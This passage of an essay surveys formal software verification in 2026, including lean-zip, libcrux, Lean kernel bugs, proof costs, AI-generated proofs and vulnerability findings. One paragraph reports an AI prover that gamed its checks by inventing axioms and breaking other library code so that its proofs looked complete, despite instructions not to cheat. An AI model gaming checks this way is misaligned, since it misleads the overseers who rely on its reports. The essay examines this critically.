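for every compression level and all data shorter than 1,073,741,824 bytes, or one gigabyte. Leo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, explains the limit in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* as a by-product of the way the AI built the proof. The proof needed an upper bound on the number of steps, and the AI chose one that was large enough to finish the job. The program may work perfectly well on a larger file, but the theorem doesn't cover it.

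The theorem is also weak enough that a "compressor" and "decompressor" that both returned their input unchanged would satisfy it. Evidence that lean-zip produces the real zlib format has to come from elsewhere, such as the original library's tests, which de Moura says it passed. The theorem does not cover damaged or malicious files that the compressor did not produce either, and those are what an attacker would send.

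*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break lean-zip that April. The author removed the theorems and documentation so that the AI model Claude would not assume there was nothing to find, then had it attack the code. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, completing 105,823,818 runs on everything from raw decompression to ZIP extraction, and found no memory fault in lean-zip's own code. This is partly because the Lean language rules out many memory errors, even in programs without theorems.

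The fuzzers did find a fault in the Lean runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program depends on. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n, with the extra 24 for bookkeeping. A 64-bit computer stores sizes only up to 2^64 − 1, and if n has that value, the sum wraps round:

24 + (2^64 − 1) = 2^64 + 23 → 23

The runtime therefore reserves 23 bytes and then lets the program read an almost unlimited amount of data into them. A 156-byte ZIP file can trigger this if the file size recorded in it is the maximum. This is the same kind of error as the midpoint bug in binary search, and it was in code that the proofs assumed to be correct. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time.

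Claude also found that lean-zip's archive parser, the part that reads the headers of a ZIP file, could crash the program. Nobody had proved any theorem about this parser, which uses the size given in the header without checking it. If the header of a tiny file gives a size of several exabytes, the program tries to allocate that much memory and crashes. The ordinary `unzip` tool first compares the size in the header with the real file.

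In both attacks, the parser passes an unchecked size to the runtime. One comparison in the parser would have stopped both for ZIP files, but other Lean programs would still have had the runtime fault. The author thought it remarkable that the fuzzers found so little, which seems fair, since similar C libraries have had memory faults for decades. But someone who had read only that lean-zip was "verified" could not have known that opening a ZIP file was the risky part.

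### The dispute over libcrux

Cryptographic code is well suited to proof because it is small, has exact standards and can do great damage if it is wrong. The angriest argument about proof in 2026 was also about cryptographic code.

The company Cryspen promoted its library libcrux as formally verified code with "the highest level of assurance", according to Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026). Symbolic Software, which audits cryptographic software, began reporting defects in February. *Verification Theatre* (2026), a preprint by its researcher Kobeissi, lists 13 in libcrux and a related library. Nine were in unproved code. One of these caused decryption failures in the messaging service Signal. Another was a message counter that could wrap round to zero and reuse values that must be unique, much the same danger as in KRACK. A separate advisory, VulnCheck's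 *libcrux before 0.0.6 Cryptographic Implementation Bug Fixes*, rates a group of libcrux defects as high severity.

Cryspen's chief research scientist, Bhargavan, replied on 12 February in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026). He acknowledged two of the defects, one of them his own mistake, and wrote that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code. He also gave figures from HACL*, an older library he had worked on, which has 135,000 lines of C and assembly generated from proved code and 1,800 lines of unproved C. In nine years its developers twice found errors in the specifications. Faults in the unproved C, little more than 1 percent of the total, were more common.

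The same day, Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026), which calls Cryspen "CE Labs", reported three errors in specifications and proofs for ML-KEM, a method for agreeing on secret keys that is meant to resist quantum computers. One error concerns decompression, which turns a number x into 3329x / 2^d, rounded to the nearest whole number. To round this way, a program adds half the divisor to the numerator, divides, and rounds down, so here it should add half of 2^d. The specification added 1,664 instead, which is correct for a neighbouring function that divides by 3,329. With d = 1, decompressing 0 should give 0, but the specification gives 1,664/2 = 832.

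The program was correct, but its specification was wrong. Because the two gave different answers, a real attempt at the proof would have failed and exposed the mistake. Symbolic Software argues that finished proofs would only have shown that the code matched a wrong definition, but that can't be right for this error. However, the build settings made the checker accept this part without checking it. They did the same for slow proofs, including one that relied on the claim that numbers from 0 to 4,095 fit into a single bit. Cryspen's documentation listed that module as fully verified.

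Bhargavan had written that Cryspen's automated checks re-verify all the code before accepting any change. The two accounts conflict, and Symbolic Software's is easier to check because it names the files and settings. None of these three errors made the running program wrong, but they undermined the claim that a machine had checked it. flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, a blog post that takes Kobeissi's side, quotes Bhargavan as later telling The Register that "we did not do great with these advisories".

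The specification errors dated from August 2024 and remained until a hostile reader went through the files, a problem De Millo, Lipton and Perlis would have recognised.

### When the translation is wrong

Cryspen verifies its Rust code indirectly. A tool called Hax translates the code into another language, F*, and engineers prove properties of the translation. Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026) looks for places where the translation differs from the Rust.

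In one case, a sum that is too large stops the F* version of the program, as it does in Rust's test builds. In Rust's release builds, the sum silently wraps round by default. An engineer can therefore prove that the program either gives the right answer or stops, while the released program carries on with a wrong answer. In another case, Hax's library specified only the type of result that rotating a number's bits produces, not its value. A cipher that rotated by 15 places instead of the 16 the standard requires would have passed the same proof, though an ordinary test would catch the error.

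Symbolic Software wrote these examples to show what Hax could miss, so they are not faults in Cryspen's products. It also confirmed that Hax performs the advertised checks on simple loops and arithmetic. Some of the gaps are easy to close, and one needed a one-line change.

AI models are even less reliable translators. In *The proof is in the spec* (2026), Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, cite a test in which Claude had to write a formal model of Etcd, a database that runs on several servers. Claude essentially produced the textbook version of the underlying algorithm. This formal model passed every automatic check but bore little resemblance to Etcd. Such specifications from leading AI models scored nearly 100 percent for syntax but about 46 percent for agreement with the real code.

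### When the checker is wrong

A proof assistant such as Lean has a small core, the kernel, that checks each step of a proof. If the kernel accepts a contradiction, anyone can use it to prove any statement.

In July 2026 Lean's developers fixed two such faults within a week. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026) credits Patrick Hulin with finding the first, with the help of an AI model. It was fairly harmless, because anyone who could exploit it already had simpler ways to cheat. The second was more serious. Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem about whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. According to the developers' account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, they released a fix an hour after receiving a report of the underlying fault.

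The method that Lean's developers recommend for checking untrusted proofs also failed to catch the fault. A separately written checker, nanoda, did not have this fault. But The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026) adds that Kumar had found a different fault in nanoda, and that one proof could exploit both. Using two checkers helps less against someone trying to get an invalid proof accepted than against ordinary mistakes.

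In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed Lean accepting another nonsense proof. The kernel was sound this time, and the fault was in a basic function for cutting up text.

An honest engineer is unlikely to hit faults like these by accident, but an AI system whose only goal is to make the checker accept a proof is more worrying. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) reports something close to gaming a proof, although de Moura writes that "a proof cannot be gamed". An early version of the paper's AI system appeared to have completed 97.1 percent of the proofs for a cryptographic library. An audit found that 11 of them relied on axioms the AI had invented and another five had broken other parts of the library. The system had been instructed not to cheat. The researchers replaced those instructions with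 automatic checks.

### Four gaps, and which of them shrink

Nearly all these failures fall into four groups.

| Gap | Examples | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Unproved neighbouring code | CompCert's front end, the 11 network and disk faults, lean-zip's parser, HACL*'s 1,800 lines | Prove it, or concentrate testing there |
| Fault in the trusted base | Lean's runtime and kernel, the prover that crashed | Fewer trusted parts, independent checkers |
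| Wrong model of the environment | The PowerPC offset, duplicated packets, installing a Wi-Fi key twice | Tests on the real system, then a better model |
| Wrong or missing specification | Requests carried out twice, ML-KEM's rounding | Readers, and tests of the specification itself |

Some cases belong in two rows. For example, the duplicated packet caused damage in unproved code, but only because the model was based on the assumption that each packet arrives once.

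**Neighbouring code** accounts for most of the known faults, 11 of 16 in the distributed systems and nine of 13 in the Cryspen libraries. Those counts depend on where people looked. Encouragingly, the largest gap is also the one that more work can reduce most directly. Some of it will remain, because a proved program always has to exchange data with something else. *ZKP Security Tools and Verification* (2026) describes this problem in zkVMs, systems that produce cryptographic evidence that a computation ran correctly. No zkVM has a proof from end to end, and engineers often shift the difficult part from one component to another instead of removing it.

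**The trusted base** also shrinks with effort. Proving the compiled program directly removes the need to trust the compiler. Google DeepMind did this with Signal's encryption code, according to *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* (Tom's Hardware). The processor must still be trusted, as Fetzer said. Many programs share these trusted parts, so both a fault in one part and its repair affect all of those programs.

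Models of the environment improve more slowly. Once engineers know that packets can arrive twice, they can add that to the model, and every later proof has to account for it. But they can't include something nobody has noticed, so some omissions will still be discovered through attacks and accidents.

**Specifications** are the hardest to get right, because they have to be checked against what people want. Some of the checking is routine. Anyone who had run the ML-KEM specification on a zero would have seen the 832. Engineers can also prove that a specification has properties it obviously should have, and check that its assumptions can be satisfied. Tolmach and Klaus give an example from an AI tool that had to formalise the wrong claim that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the right answer is 9 × 5 = 45). The tool declared x to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so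 the statement covers no cases and the false conclusion becomes provable. An automatic search for a value that satisfies the assumptions would have exposed this. No such check would have revealed that pilots react more slowly than the 737 MAX's designers assumed.

Engineers can also find faults in the code itself while attempting a proof. When Apple set out to prove its implementation of ML-DSA correct, a signature method from the same family as ML-KEM, it found a missing step that could have given wrong results in rare cases. Its existing tests would not have caught the fault. Its engineers also found an error in someone else's proof.

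### What "proved" should mean on a label

The DeepMind team says it proved that the encryption part of one compiled version of Signal matches a specification. That doesn't stop someone who picks up an unlocked phone from reading the messages. Tom's Hardware nevertheless takes the result to mean that Signal is safe, and calls earlier proved programs "in practical terms, bulletproof".

Developers often describe their proofs more carefully than headlines do. Apple states that its proofs assume a correct compiler and that, for ML-DSA, they don't cover every message length, so it tests the rest. Anthropic limits its proofs about 123 libraries to the properties, inputs and assumptions written into each one, according to the Ukrainian report *Приховані помилки у ПЗ* from РБК-Україна. Anthropic also released FlashProve, a tool that shows which AI model produced a reply. Help Net Security's *Anthropic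 open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* reports that the company would not promise that the paper, the protocol proved in Lean and the running code all agree.

A developer who writes "proved" should give the property, the inputs it covers, the exact version of the code, the parts nobody proved, the main assumptions, and which checker accepted the proof and when. The date matters because of cases like libcrux, where the documentation claimed checks that the default build skipped. For lean-zip, a fair label would be:

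*For any data under one gigabyte, decompressing what this library has compressed returns the original. Lean has checked the proof. It assumes that Lean's kernel, compiler and runtime and the hardware work correctly. It does not cover the ZIP archive parser.*

This is longer than "verified", but a buyer can act on it, for instance by testing the parser or putting it in a separate compartment.

Claiming too little for a proof would also be a mistake. CompCert produced no wrong code in six years of processor time, which is strong evidence that a proof is more than another opinion about the code, even if, as Fetzer argued, it is only about a model. Kobeissi found that Amazon's verified cryptographic library has the same types of gap as Cryspen's, but that Amazon manages them differently, through documentation and the way it runs the proofs. Charter would have had little to sue over if the British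 ministry had claimed only that a computer had checked the top two of VIPER's four descriptions against each other.

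## How much software can be proved, and at what cost

Two results from computer science limit what can be proved about software, but they rule out much less than people commonly suppose. People who say that software is too complicated to prove correct often cite them.

### What no tool can do

In 1936 Alan Turing showed that no program can tell, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop. Suppose someone claims to have written one, called H. A programmer can then write another program, D, which reads the text of any program P and does the following:

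1. D asks H whether P stops when P receives its own text as input.
2. If H answers yes, D loops forever.
3. If H answers no, D stops.

The programmer now runs D on its own text. If H predicts that D will stop, D loops forever, and if H predicts that D will loop, D stops. H is wrong either way, so it can't exist.

In 1953, Henry Rice extended Turing's result to every property of what programs compute, except trivial ones that hold for all programs or for none. For example, if a division by zero is added after the last line of a program that contains no other division, the new program divides by zero exactly when the original stops. A tool that could always detect division by zero could therefore determine whether the original stops, which Turing showed to be impossible in general.

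Every verification tool must therefore sometimes give a wrong answer, run forever or give up. But this doesn't mean that any particular program is impossible to verify. Consider a loop that starts with a positive whole number n, halves it if it is even, replaces it with 3n + 1 if it is odd, and repeats until it reaches 1. Nobody has proved that this loop stops for every starting number, a problem known as the Collatz conjecture. A brake controller has no need for such a loop. It is more likely to have one that reads each of 16 sensors once, and a tool can prove that this loop stops.

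The other result is that the number of possible states grows exponentially with memory. A real computer has finite memory, so in principle a tool could check every state, but each extra bit doubles the work because n bits have 2^n possible states. A single kilobyte has 2^8192 states, a number with more than 2,400 digits. Programs that run at the same time cause similar growth. Two programs of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and three such programs in about 5.5 trillion.

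Invariants avoid most of this counting because one statement can cover all the states, as it does for binary search. Somebody still has to find the invariant, and messy programs usually have complicated ones. Engineers who want a proof therefore design the program to be easier to prove correct. The designers of seL4, for example, let almost nothing interrupt the kernel while it runs and left most decisions about memory to programs outside it.

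So theory gives no reason to exempt critical software from proof, but it does count against a rule that lets suppliers write whatever they like and expect a tool to prove it correct afterwards.

### Proof by hand

seL4, the kernel that kept DARPA's hackers away from the helicopter's flight controls, has about 8,700 lines of C. Gerwin Klein, June Andronick and their colleagues reported in 2009 that the proof took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines, or 23 lines of proof for each line of code. Designing and writing the kernel had taken only about two person-years. Nine of the 20 went into tools and libraries that later projects could reuse, and the team thought a second kernel of the same kind would need about six. Testing and use had already revealed 16 faults in the C code, and the proof revealed another 144.

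CompCert, a formally verified C compiler, took less work. In 2009 Xavier Leroy, who led the project, put it at about three person-years and 42,000 lines, three quarters of them proof.

The driverless trains on line 14 of the Paris Metro, which opened in 1998, use safety-critical software with 86,000 lines of Ada, ten times the size of seL4. Its engineers used the B method. They wrote an abstract model, added detail in steps, proved that each step conformed to the one before, and translated the last model into code. This produced about 27,800 statements to prove. Tools proved 92 percent of them automatically, and people proved the other 2,250 or so in about seven person-months, according to Jean-Raymond Abrial, who invented the method. The seven person-months don't include writing the 115,000 lines of models. The engineers did no unit testing of the proved code, and Abrial knew of no fault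 found in it since.

Airbus got one kind of proof with even less work. In 2003 a French abstract interpretation tool, Astrée, proved that 132,000 lines of flight-control code for the A340 contained no run-time errors, such as overflow or division by zero. The analysis took 80 minutes on an ordinary PC. But Astrée's developers had designed it for this family of programs, which avoid many of the features that make C hard to analyse. Airbus's unit proofs cover more than run-time errors and take more work, because an engineer has to write a contract for each function. The company insisted on methods that its normal software engineers could use on normal computers without a team of logicians.

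These projects differ in cost per line by a factor of a hundred or more. Much of the difference comes from programming style. A kernel constantly manipulates memory through pointers, so a change in one place can affect almost anything else, whereas train control is mostly simple logic. Cost also depends on the property being proved, since showing that a program never divides by zero is far easier than showing that it does everything its users want.

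### What Amazon proves, models and tests

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, uses formal methods more widely than most companies, but it proves only a small part of its code correct. Two of its engineers, Marc Brooker and Ankush Desai, described how it uses them in *Systems Correctness Practices at Amazon Web Services* (2025).

AWS proves code only for components that many services share or that keep customers apart. It has verified the core of Cedar (a language for access rules), some cryptographic routines, and certain properties of Firecracker (the software that isolates customers' virtual machines). For storage and databases, engineers usually model the design in TLA+ or in P, a newer language that looks more like ordinary programming. They used P when the storage service S3 began to guarantee that programs always read the latest version of their data. Engineers mostly use tests to check whether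 the code follows the design. They compare it with a simple reference program on random inputs, simulate unlucky timings and deliberately cause failures.

Some of the benefits that AWS reports are gains in speed. With a model to check each idea, engineers could attempt optimisations that would otherwise have been too risky. In the Aurora database, they cut a distributed commit from two network round trips to one and a half. Other AWS engineers reported in 2024 that they had spent four years replacing the program that authorises requests to AWS, which runs a billion times a second. The new version, which they proved correct, was three times as fast as the old one.

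These are a company's accounts of its own successes, and the DynamoDB outage came later in the same year as Brooker and Desai's. The accounts still show that proof can pay for itself when a component is small, heavily used and expensive to get wrong. AI may make proof worthwhile for smaller companies too. Thoughtworks, a consultancy, finds that coding agents have reduced the work of using TLA+ and made it more valuable, though teams still have to review the specifications.

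### The size of everything else

Most critical products contain far more code than seL4. The figures for medical devices in the table come from Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Pour repérer des bugs dans des logiciels sensibles*. Those for Linux and a car are common estimates, and the car figure is especially rough. The last column uses seL4's rate of 20 person-years per 8,700 lines.

| Software | Lines of code | Person-years at seL4's rate |
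|---|---|---|
| Pacemaker | 80,000 | 180 |
| Infusion pump | 170,000 | 390 |
| MRI scanner | 7 million | 16,000 |
| Linux kernel | 40 million | 92,000 |
| Modern car | 100 million | 230,000 |

Nobody would pay to verify the last three. Even at the lower rate the seL4 team expected for a second kernel, verifying a car's software would take about 70,000 person-years. A pacemaker's software would take about 55 person-years at that rate, which is expensive but possible for a device that a company sells for many years.

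Total size overstates how much code must be proved, though. Much of a car's code runs the maps, music and screens, and a proof about the brakes can leave that code out if something like seL4 isolates it. The Metro's engineers likewise proved the software that could cause a collision and used other methods for the rest. So before 2026, hand proof was realistic for perhaps tens of thousands of lines in a product, provided the engineers had planned for it from the start, but not for the old C libraries that so many products depend on.

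### Turning a fuzz test into a theorem

Computers have only recently been able to write proofs of this kind. Help Net Security's *Researchers develop technique to prevent software bugs* (2024) describes Baldur, an AI system that writes a complete proof and tries again if the proof checker rejects it. Baldur and an older tool together proved nearly 66 percent of the theorems in the test. Later, Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* found that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, could complete many complicated steps by itself but still needed an expert as "project manager".

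On 22 October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem published results on a very different scale. Claude had proved that 239 test programs, which exercise 123 open-source libraries, do not crash. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) argues that verification no longer takes the years of expert work that made it impractical for most projects.

The test programs came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously fuzzes widely used open-source software. For each library, somebody has written one or more short programs, called entry points, that take a string of bytes and pass it to the library, for instance as an image to decode.

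An entry point already contains most of a specification, because its author has decided which functions to call and what counts as a failure. To make it a theorem, one only has to replace "the inputs we tried" with "every input":

for every input x shorter than 64 MB, the program run on x exits normally

The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so no fuzzer could try a noticeable fraction of them. Exiting normally means that the program does not crash, misuse memory or fail an assertion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Assertions can make the theorem much stronger. If a test asserts that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original, the proof has to establish that as well. Without assertions, the proof shows only that the program does not crash or misuse memory.

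Claude wrote the proofs in Rocq, the proof assistant (formerly Coq) that Leroy used for CompCert, and Rocq's kernel checked them. The project took a few weeks.

### Why the proofs are about machine code

Claude proved the theorems about compiled RISC-V code, not the C source. The C standard leaves the effect of many mistakes undefined, including the signed overflow in binary search, and a compiler may then do anything. Machine instructions have no such gaps. Proving theorems about them also removes the need to trust the compiler, and it works on existing software. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, describes this as the main advantage, because nobody has to rewrite old code in a language designed for proof. RISC-V also has a small, openly published instruction set, so it is easier to model than an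 Intel processor.

However, most phones and servers don't use RISC-V. Compiling the same library for another processor, or with another version of the compiler, produces a different program, which the theorem doesn't cover. A fault in the C code that is harmless in one compiled program could be dangerous in another. This matters less for an infusion pump or a brake controller, because the manufacturer chooses the processor and can ship exactly the program it verified.

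The proofs also assume a simplified computer. It runs a single thread, or sequence of instructions, and has a fixed amount of memory and a model of how Linux responds. Each program is statically linked, meaning it contains all the library code it needs instead of loading it at startup. Servers often share a library among many threads, and a library that is safe with one thread can crash with two.

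The 64 MB limit is easier to deal with because an application can refuse larger files. This takes one comparison and ensures that the product satisfies the theorem's assumption.

### What turned up

Claude found hundreds of faults that years of fuzzing had missed. РБК-Україна lists several:

- A counter in a decompression routine could drop below its minimum, after which the program might write outside its memory.
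- An image decoder failed only on inputs of about 64 MB and with more than 2 GB of memory.
- One program could read outside its permitted memory if operations on files happened in a particular order.
- An error of logic let a user get round a limit on loading files.

Another fault, listed in the public register of security vulnerabilities, was in libexpat, which a great many programs use to read XML files.

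The image decoder shows what a proof adds. Fuzzers generally use small inputs because they can run far more of them in an hour, so they might never have tried a file that large, but the proof had to cover it. No invariant could hold at that point in the program, and the failed proof attempt revealed the fault.

When Claude found a fault, it repaired the code and proved the repaired program. That proof doesn't protect anyone until the library's maintainers accept the repair and users install it.

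Two side projects went beyond proving that software doesn't crash. In one, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib conforms to the published standard, RFC 1950. In the other, it wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and proved that it follows a formal description of how the usual interpreter, CPython, behaves. That description could be wrong, so the researchers ran 1.7 million random programs through both interpreters. The results agreed in 99.95 percent of cases, and the remaining 850 or so were all known edge cases.

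### Proof size and price

The proofs run to about 180 million lines. OpenNET reports roughly 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions, or 33 lines of proof per instruction. The experts who verified seL4 needed 23 lines of proof per line of C, and a line of C usually becomes several instructions. Claude's proofs are therefore several times as long for the same amount of code, although they mostly prove much less. Proofs this long would be impractical for a person to write, but length matters little when a machine both writes and checks them.

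Chuyue Sun and colleagues built an AI tool that verified Signal's messaging protocol in half a day for less than $500, according to Inc. Russia. A comparable job had taken three specialists five months. If a specialist costs $15,000 a month, that is $225,000, or 450 times as much. The comparison may be a little unfair to the specialists, because a proof is easier when someone has already worked out how to state the problem, but even a tenfold saving would change which projects can afford verification.

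Investors seem convinced. &Truth has raised $70 million to automate verification, and a rival, Harmonic, has raised $295 million. Sun has joined &Truth, and Clark Barrett, who helped to develop Reluplex, is one of its founders.

### Reasons for caution

Anthropic sells the AI model that wrote the proofs, and Theorem sells verification, so both have a commercial interest in the result. An outsider can check a published proof by running Rocq, without trusting either company or waiting for someone to repeat the experiment, and Anthropic has invited people to do so. The outsider would also have to read the formal model of the processor and of Linux, since a mistake there could make the theorems meaningless.

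But Anthropic is publishing only some of the material, including the proofs for programs that needed no changes and the specifications for programs that Claude could not prove. The count of 123 libraries therefore leaves out the failures. OSS-Fuzz covers more than a thousand projects, and if the researchers started with the smaller and simpler ones, as most people would, the rest will be harder to prove.

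The property is also narrow, because a decoder that turned every photograph into a black rectangle would satisfy a no-crash theorem. In December, Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reported a fault in Caliptra, a security component built into chips, that could let it run unverified firmware without anything crashing.

This method would suit CrowdStrike's failure best of the five well-known ones, because a program read a file and then went past the end of a list. The AWS outage and the overdoses in Tyler depended on the timing of several tasks, which a single-threaded model leaves out, and Boeing's software did not crash.

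Will Wilson, who heads the testing company Antithesis, is more sceptical. According to Inc. Russia, he says that a proof does not protect against hardware failures or users' mistakes. His company spent millions of dollars on formal verification, and its own tests then found further faults in the verified code. Wilson sells testing, so he has an interest in this conclusion, but Fonseca and colleagues found much the same in three research systems. His experience is weak evidence of whether the proof was worth having, which depends on how many faults it had already removed.

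### Keeping a proof up to date

A proof covers one version of a program, and most programs change. The seL4 team found that a small local change usually needed little new proof, but one feature that made up about 5 percent of the code took a person-year to prove because it affected so many other parts of the kernel. According to Inc. Russia, Apple is cautious about updating its proved cryptographic library because the audits take so long. Such delays are tolerable for cryptography, where the standards rarely change, but they would be very awkward for a web browser, and dangerous if they held up an urgent repair.

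Proofs can also stop working even if the program hasn't changed. *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI* (Ochem, 2026) describes code for moving data in memory that Ochem had proved seven years earlier with tools sold by his employer, AdaCore. The code was still correct, but the latest version of the proof tool could no longer prove it. These tools search for a proof by trial and error, and a new version may search in a different order and run out of time. Ochem knew he could fix this by finding the failed checks and adding hints, but that would have taken several days, and he had put it off for years because he already knew the code was correct.

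He eventually gave the job to an AI agent. AI is well suited to repairing proofs, because the old proof contains most of the reasoning and the checker immediately rejects a bad repair. An agent that can write 600,000 lines of proof for one program can presumably do it again for the next release, though somebody has to pay for the computing each time. For old code, the cost of maintaining the proof may matter more than the cost of first writing it. A regulator that requires proof should therefore require it for every release, or the requirement will cover only the first version submitted.

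### Specifications as the new bottleneck

As proofs become easier to produce, people spend most of their time specifying what to prove. Succinct, a company that used Claude to verify a cryptographic protocol, reports in *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* that most of the human work went into statements and definitions, which people reviewed over dozens of rounds. Such a review may involve reading only a few lines for a mathematical theorem, but it can involve a thousand lines of Lean for a full protocol. Succinct still found this much easier than checking every argument in the original paper by hand, and made it easier still by having Claude display the formal statements beside the English ones.

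Metz, a technology reporter at the *New York Times*, explains that AI's success in mathematics doesn't automatically carry over to software. The rules of mathematics have been settled for centuries, but with software someone first has to specify how the program should behave, and designers can't anticipate everything that will happen once people use it.

Researchers at Anthropic took older versions of four open-source projects that contained 21 known logic errors, and asked the model Claude Mythos 5 to find the errors by trying to argue informally that the code was correct. The model found eight when it had to work out for itself what rule the code should obey, and all 21 when the researchers told it the rule.

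The difference somewhat exaggerates the effect, because telling Claude which rule the code breaks also hints at where to look. Recent models also recognised most of the older errors from memory, which would raise both scores. But the result suggests that a lack of information about the code's purpose limited Claude more than its reasoning about the code did.

Klein and Andronick, who now run the verification company Proofcraft, warn that letting AI write the specifications too could give developers a false sense of security, Inc. Russia reports. If the same AI writes the program and the specification, one misunderstanding can appear in both, and the proof will still succeed. Automated tools compete with the expert verification their company sells, but they also know better than almost anyone what a specification involves. Their warning is consistent with the test in which AI-written specifications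 were nearly always grammatical but agreed with the real code less than half the time.

So it makes sense to look for specifications that already exist. The successes of 2026 mostly used one of these:

- **a rule for all programs**, such as never reading outside an array
- **an existing test**, such as an entry point for a fuzzer
- **a published standard**, such as RFC 1950 or the standards for encryption
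- **an older program** that the new one has to match, such as CPython or AWS's previous authorisation engine

Many people have read, used or argued over each of them for reasons unrelated to the proof, so an AI cannot quietly replace them with a convenient specification of its own.

Critical software often has no such source for the property that matters most. For example, no standard defines when a 737 should push its own nose down. In those cases people have to write the specification, and that work is valuable in itself. Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss* reports that proving critical parts of its Monad blockchain exposed faults that Claude Opus 4.8 had missed, and that verification often made the design simpler. This is again a company's own account, but engineers have said the same about formal specification for decades.

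### What could meet a requirement now

The answer depends on the property as much as on the software.

| Software | Property | Could it meet a proof requirement? |
|---|---|---|
| Single-threaded libraries that read files or messages | Never crashes or misuses memory, up to a stated input size | Often, even for existing code |
| Cryptography and data compression | Matches the published standard | Yes, with regular work to keep the proof current |
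| Small controllers, guards and kernels | Meets a complete specification | Yes, if engineers design them for proof |
| Services spread over many computers | The design never breaks stated rules | Yes for the design, seldom for all the code |
| A whole operating system or car | Full correctness | No |
| Neural networks that interpret images or give advice | Right answers | No, because nobody can write the specification |

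Only the entry for existing libraries changed in 2026, and it rests largely on one study by two companies. "Often" is a judgement about what a competent team could now do with the same tools, and it would be too strong for multithreaded libraries. Nobody has yet shown that a regulator could routinely check proofs of existing libraries.

These could be combined in an infusion pump. Proving all 170,000 lines of its software would be too expensive, but its maker could prove that the code that reads messages from the hospital network never misuses memory, whatever messages arrive. It could also put the dose limit in a small guard of perhaps a thousand lines and prove that the pump never exceeds it. Proving the guard would take a little over two person-years by hand at seL4's rate, and probably much less with AI. Doctors and engineers would still have to agree on the right limit for each drug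 and patient, and on how long the pump can safely stop.

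## AI attackers, AI-written code and the tolerance for unproved software

Tested software built up its good record while people wrote the code and only a few experts had the skill and patience to search it for obscure faults. AI models now write code and search for faults quickly and cheaply. Hoare thought the rarest faults were best left alone as long as people kept using a program in the same way, but attackers use it differently.

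### Accidents and attacks

Suppose a program fails on one input in a billion. A device that handles one random input per second will then fail about once in 32 years, and its owner will probably have replaced it by then. But an attacker who knows which input causes the failure can send that input every time.

An attacker can also find that input by reading the code. If a program fails only when a 32-bit number in a file has one particular value, random testing needs about 4 billion tries on average to hit it, but someone who reads the code may see the problem in minutes. Rare faults were fairly safe from attackers mainly because careful reading took skilled people a long time, and AI has greatly reduced the skilled labor it requires.

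A simple model shows what cheaper searching does. Suppose a program has N dangerous faults and an attacker has a chance s of finding any particular one. If the chances are independent, the attacker finds at least one with probability

1 − (1 − s)^N

With 100 faults and s = 1 percent, the attacker's probability of success is 63 percent. If better tools raise s to 10 percent, the attacker is almost certain to succeed. If the defenders then remove 90 of the 100 faults, the probability falls only to 65 percent, about what it was at first. A proof that rules out every fault of the kind the attacker needs makes N zero, so the attacker's skill does not matter as long as the proof's assumptions hold.

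Real searches are less independent than this, because people with similar tools tend to find the same faults. Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* reports that in May 2026 Linus Torvalds, the founder of Linux, called the kernel's private security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers with the same AI tools kept reporting the same faults. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that the developers of OpenSSH, a widely used program for remote logins, have also seen researchers independently rediscover faults that AI tools had already found. This overlap helps defenders who fix faults quickly, since they remove the ones that attackers would probably have found first. But attackers can probably also find the faults that defenders know about and haven't yet fixed.

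None of this makes accidents more likely. A brake controller that takes inputs only from its own sensors is about as safe as it was before, unless an attacker can reach it through another part of the car. The old record is much weaker evidence of safety for software that reads files, messages or web pages from strangers.

### What Project Glasswing found

In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at finding vulnerabilities (faults that an attacker can use). Anthropic also ran the model on more than 1,000 open-source projects. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), by 22 May the model had flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in them and rated 6,202 of these high or critical in severity.

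Outside security firms had reviewed only 1,900 of these candidates, or 8 percent, and confirmed 1,726 as real, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*. Echo, the software supply chain company that compiled the figures, warns that the 1,900 were probably not a random sample. Anthropic gives priority to the most serious candidates, so the 91 percent confirmation rate may not hold for the other 21,119. Even if only a third of those were real, they would add about 7,000 vulnerabilities in software that people had reviewed, tested and in many cases fuzzed for years.

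The model also overstated the severity of 13 of the 27 published findings that by then had entries in the public register of vulnerabilities, and understated one. It had rated eight of the 27 critical, but only one kept that rating after the maintainers and independent assessors scored them. In two cases the attacker would already have needed privileged credentials, which is hard to tell from source code alone. The ratings were more accurate in a larger sample, where reviewers agreed that 1,094 (62 percent) of 1,752 candidates the model had rated high or critical were that serious.

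Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals, which had grown considerably by November:

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
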